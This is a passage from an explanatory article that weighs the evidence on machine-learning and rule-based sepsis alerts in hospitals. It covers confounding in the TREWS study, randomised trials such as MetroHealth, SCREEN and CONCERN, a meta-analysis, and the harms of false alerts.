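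| Alerts confirmed | 420 | 160 | 580 |
| Deaths among confirmed | 42 | 32 | 74 (12.8%) |
| Alerts not confirmed | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Deaths among not confirmed | 18 | 48 | 66 (15.7%) |

Mortality is 19% lower in the confirmed group, although confirmation did nothing.

The TREWS researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. In the example, this would mean comparing patients within each column, where the death rates are identical, so the false benefit would disappear. But, as in the adoption study, they could not adjust for what was missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looked or what the doctor already suspected. Freethink points out that patients whose alerts got a late response may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team. Such a team might be slow both to confirm the alert and to provide other care.

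The remaining bias could also have led the study to understate the benefit, if providers confirmed alerts fastest for the patients who were sickest from sepsis itself. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 18.7%.

Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation. Even with perfect adjustment, it wouldn't show how care at a hospital with TREWS compares with care at one without it.

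Medical Xpress' *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022) reported that patients were 20% less likely to die of sepsis "because" of the AI system. The commentary on the Epic model wrongly calls the study a trial.

### Randomised trials in adults

A randomised trial avoids the problem of who confirms which alert, because random assignment determines whose alerts staff can see. Of the five such trials in the table, two tested machine-learning alerts for sepsis, one tested a machine-learning model for deterioration, and one tested a fixed rule. The fifth tested reminders about treating patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

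| Trial | Source of the alert | What the researchers randomised | Patients | Deaths with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Learned (original Epic model) | Patients | 598 | 6.0% v 9.9%, could be chance |
| Thailand | Learned | Shifts | 574 | No benefit reported |
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia | Fixed rule (qSOFA) | Wards | 60,055 | 15% lower |
| CONCERN, United States | Learned (nurses' records) | Hospital units | 60,893 | 35.6% lower |
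| Paging trial | Reminder about treatment | Patients | 1,377 | 8.4% v 8.3% |

### Two learned alerts that sped up antibiotics

In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised adults in MetroHealth's emergency department from August to December 2019, using the last digit of each patient's ID number to decide whether staff could see an early-warning alert. In one group, the software flagged the patient on the department's tracking board and notified a pharmacist. In the other, it recorded the alert without showing it to staff, so both groups consisted of patients who had triggered it.

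| | Alert shown (285) | Alert hidden (313) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 h | 3.0 h | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Median length of stay | 3.2 days | 4.0 days | 0.12 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |
| Returned to hospital within 28 days | 24.6% | 30.7% | 0.096 |

"Days alive and out of hospital" combines the three outcomes below it. All three were better with the alert, but each difference on its own could be due to chance. For deaths, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of 8 percentage points to a slight increase.

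The gain was larger among the 341 patients whose alert came before antibiotics, when it could still affect how soon they were treated. Their median time to antibiotics was 2.7 hours with the alert and 3.6 hours without it. Doctors ordered the drugs sooner, and patients received them 0.4 hours after the order instead of 0.7. A risk prediction can't by itself speed up the delivery of a drug that a doctor has already ordered, so the pharmacists probably contributed to the gain.

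This was the same model that did badly at Michigan. In MetroHealth's silent test it had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a PPV of 27%, but it was predicting a different outcome, which was death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with suspected infection. Tarabichi also stresses that the trial tested the model together with clinicians' judgement, whereas the Michigan study tested the model alone. A model with disappointing accuracy may still be useful if a pharmacist and a doctor respond to its alerts together.

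The effect may be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the trial ended early because the workflow was so effective. Trials that stop when the results look good tend to overstate the benefit, because chance may have inflated the results at that point. The same staff also treated both groups at the same time, so if they hurried to flagged patients at the expense of the others, the alert would look more effective than it was.

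*Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, by Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya, describes a trial in a Thai emergency department. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of 256 patients received antibiotics within the one-hour target with the alert, compared with 60.1% of 318 without it, a difference of about one patient in 12.

But the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Many of the additional patients may have gone from just over an hour to just under it. They count as successes under a one-hour target, though a few minutes would hardly change anyone's chance of survival. The trial also randomised whole shifts. Patients on the same shift share staff, so the 574 patients provide less information than if the trial had randomised each one separately.

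### Two large trials that found fewer deaths

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which ran on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, a short version of SOFA, and fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first the software recorded alerts on every ward without showing them. Every two months, it began showing them on five more wards, in random order. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had been trained by the hospitals and were expected to acknowledge it and document their response.

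*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, a news summary of a sepsis-screening trial, reports an adjusted relative risk of 0.85 for death in hospital within 90 days. Within 12 hours of an alert, staff who could see it were 30% more likely to test lactate and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids than staff who could not.

The result depends on adjustment more than one might expect in a randomised trial, because in a stepped design most patients without visible alerts come from the early months and most patients with them from the later ones. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic changed the patient population during the trial. An alert fired for 17.6% of patients while alerts were hidden and 14.6% while they were visible. Staff could not have acted on an alert before a patient's first one fired, so either the patients differed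 or staff recorded their vital signs differently.

The 15% reduction in deaths is also hard to explain by earlier lactate tests and fluids alone. It applies to all patients on the wards, but only about one in seven set off an alert. If half of the deaths were among those patients, the alert would have had to prevent 30% of deaths in that group to lower the total by 15%. Closer attention from staff may have helped in ways the orders don't show.

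CONCERN, whose green, yellow and red scores clinicians discussed in the interviews about trust, had a larger effect. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, compared with patients under usual care, patients whose care team saw the scores had a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care.

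The additional transfers may explain how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients in time. Many tests of deterioration models use transfers as their only measure, and a hospital that did the same here would conclude that the alert had made patients worse.

CONCERN also suggests that an alert can be useful even if it reflects what some clinicians already suspect. The model works from nurses' records, and Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it makes nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole care team. A doctor can therefore learn something from a score that only reflects what the nurse already suspected. The original Epic model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, but largely from orders, which the doctor had often placed herself.

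A reduction of more than a third is surprisingly large for a coloured score that doesn't prescribe any treatment. The staff knew whether they had the scores, and the people who developed the system also ran the trial. A second trial by an independent group would show whether other hospitals can expect a similar reduction.

### From faster treatment to fewer deaths

Studies of alerts can measure process outcomes, such as how quickly staff give antibiotics, or patient outcomes, such as survival. Even if faster treatment saves lives, an alert may speed it up too little for a trial of ordinary size to detect any effect on deaths.

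The observational studies described at the start found that the risk of death rises by 4–9% for each hour without antibiotics. If the delay causes all of that rise, the 0.7 hours saved in the MetroHealth trial would lower mortality by about 3–6% in relative terms. Deaths within 28 days were 40% lower in the trial. Faster antibiotics can't account for most of that difference, so the rest would have to come from chance or from other improvements in care.

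A trial would need about 70,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative reduction in mortality, from 8% to 7.6%. MetroHealth's trial had about 300 in each. Finding no clear effect on deaths in a trial that small doesn't show that the alert is useless, and any large effect would probably be inflated by chance.

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a randomised trial of paging alerts for patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of not receiving the recommended treatments within three hours. The alerts raised the share who received complete care from 17.1% to 22.7%, but mortality was almost identical in the two groups. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to determine whether the alerts affect mortality. Its results are compatible with a difference of about 3 percentage points in either direction.

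Reviews of the field find the same imbalance. Taj and colleagues identified nine studies that compared care for adult medical patients with and without AI decision support. Process measures improved consistently. Four studies reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised, and the fourth tested a model that reads heart tracings. The review left out SCREEN because it excluded systems based on fixed rules, and it does not include CONCERN. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) found 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis models in emergency departments, only three of which measured clinical outcomes.

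### The meta-analysis and its mix of designs

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the nine studies of electronic alerts that reported deaths, the relative risk of death was 0.78 (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.92). If 14% of patients would otherwise die, the average across all the studies, that would mean about three fewer deaths per 100 patients.

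Only one of the 22 studies, the MetroHealth trial, was randomised. Most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced its alert. Tarabichi lists several problems with such comparisons. Staff may work differently when they know somebody is watching. Recorded sepsis mortality has fallen over time anyway, perhaps because care improved or because doctors now diagnose milder cases. The alert itself may also lead doctors to find milder cases, as may have happened with the vendor's model for children.

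Kim and colleagues rated 16 of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias, which seems generous. Taj and colleagues used the same type of rating for non-randomised studies and note that "low risk" means a study is comparable to a well-conducted randomised trial. They gave none of their three studies that rating.

Electronic alerts may be no better than other ways of alerting staff. The relative risk was 0.78 for electronic alerts and 0.86 for non-electronic alerts, such as announcements within the department. The interval for non-electronic alerts ran from 0.68 to 1.07 and overlapped so much with the interval for electronic alerts that the effects could be the same. The 0.78 also isn't specific to AI, because the electronic group includes alerts with fixed rules.

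The results for treatment also favour alerts but vary more. Patients with electronic alerts were 24% more likely to receive antibiotics on time, but the effect differed widely between hospitals. A statistical test across all types of alert also suggested that small studies with unfavourable results on antibiotic timing may have gone unpublished.

A stronger non-randomised design compares hospitals that have an alert with hospitals that don't have it yet. Escobar and colleagues used this design to study the Advance Alert Monitor, a machine-learning model that predicts deterioration, in 19 American hospitals. Nurses working remotely reviewed its hourly scores. As Taj and colleagues report, mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower in hospitals that had introduced the system, or three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. General improvements in care would have affected both groups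 of hospitals, so they are a less likely explanation for the difference. But the order in which hospitals introduced the system was not random, and those that were ready early may have differed in other ways.

### What false alerts cost patients and staff

A false alert can lead to antibiotics, fluids, tests or a transfer that a patient doesn't need. A study can detect this harm only if it includes patients who had false alerts. The TREWS outcome study included only patients with sepsis, so its result leaves out any harm to patients with false alerts. The MetroHealth study covered everyone who set off the alert, and SCREEN covered everyone on the wards, so their mortality figures include any deaths that false alerts caused.

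Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, encourage resistant bacteria and lead to *Clostridioides difficile*, a serious bowel infection. Tarabichi recalls that when a proposed quality measure pushed American hospitals to treat pneumonia faster, researchers documented more misdiagnoses and overuse of antibiotics. In the MetroHealth trial, about 70% of patients received antibiotics whether or not staff could see the alert, and diagnoses of *C. difficile* did not differ. These results are reassuring but far from conclusive, because a trial of 598 patients could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points in antibiotic use and had little chance of detecting a change in a rare infection.

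Antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections rose at another hospital after it introduced an electronic sepsis alert, according to a study cited in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for SCREEN. The study found an association, so something else may have caused the rise.

The paging trial had more direct measures of overtreatment. Doctors stopped antibiotics early in 35.1% of patients with paging alerts and 33.4% of those without, and all cultures were negative in 69.0% and 68.2%, respectively. The pages did not clearly make overtreatment more common. But many of the patients whose antibiotics were stopped early may never have needed them, and the pages sped up their treatment too. The negative cultures are harder to interpret, because many patients who do have sepsis also have negative cultures.

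The clearest change in SCREEN was in fluid orders, which more than doubled after an alert. Fluids can help a patient whose circulation is failing and harm one whose heart or kidneys can't cope with them, as Adam Hart feared for the woman on dialysis. The increase in orders doesn't show how many patients fell into each group. Critical Care Reviews, an appraisal service for intensive care research, says that even a small reduction in mortality can matter when many hospitals use an alert, but that hospitals must weigh this benefit against antibiotic complications, false positives and escalating treatment.

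There is less data on the staff time that alerts take than on their other drawbacks. MetroHealth's alert fired fewer than 12 times a day in its silent test. If each alert took ten minutes, 12 would take two hours, and at a PPV of 27% about an hour and a half of that would go to patients without the serious outcome the hospital was trying to predict. MetroHealth also spent about two years on the project, involved its pharmacists in each response and held regular meetings to review the data. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the hospital improved care without adding resources, but Tarabichi does not report how many hours this work took or what staff would otherwise have done with that time.
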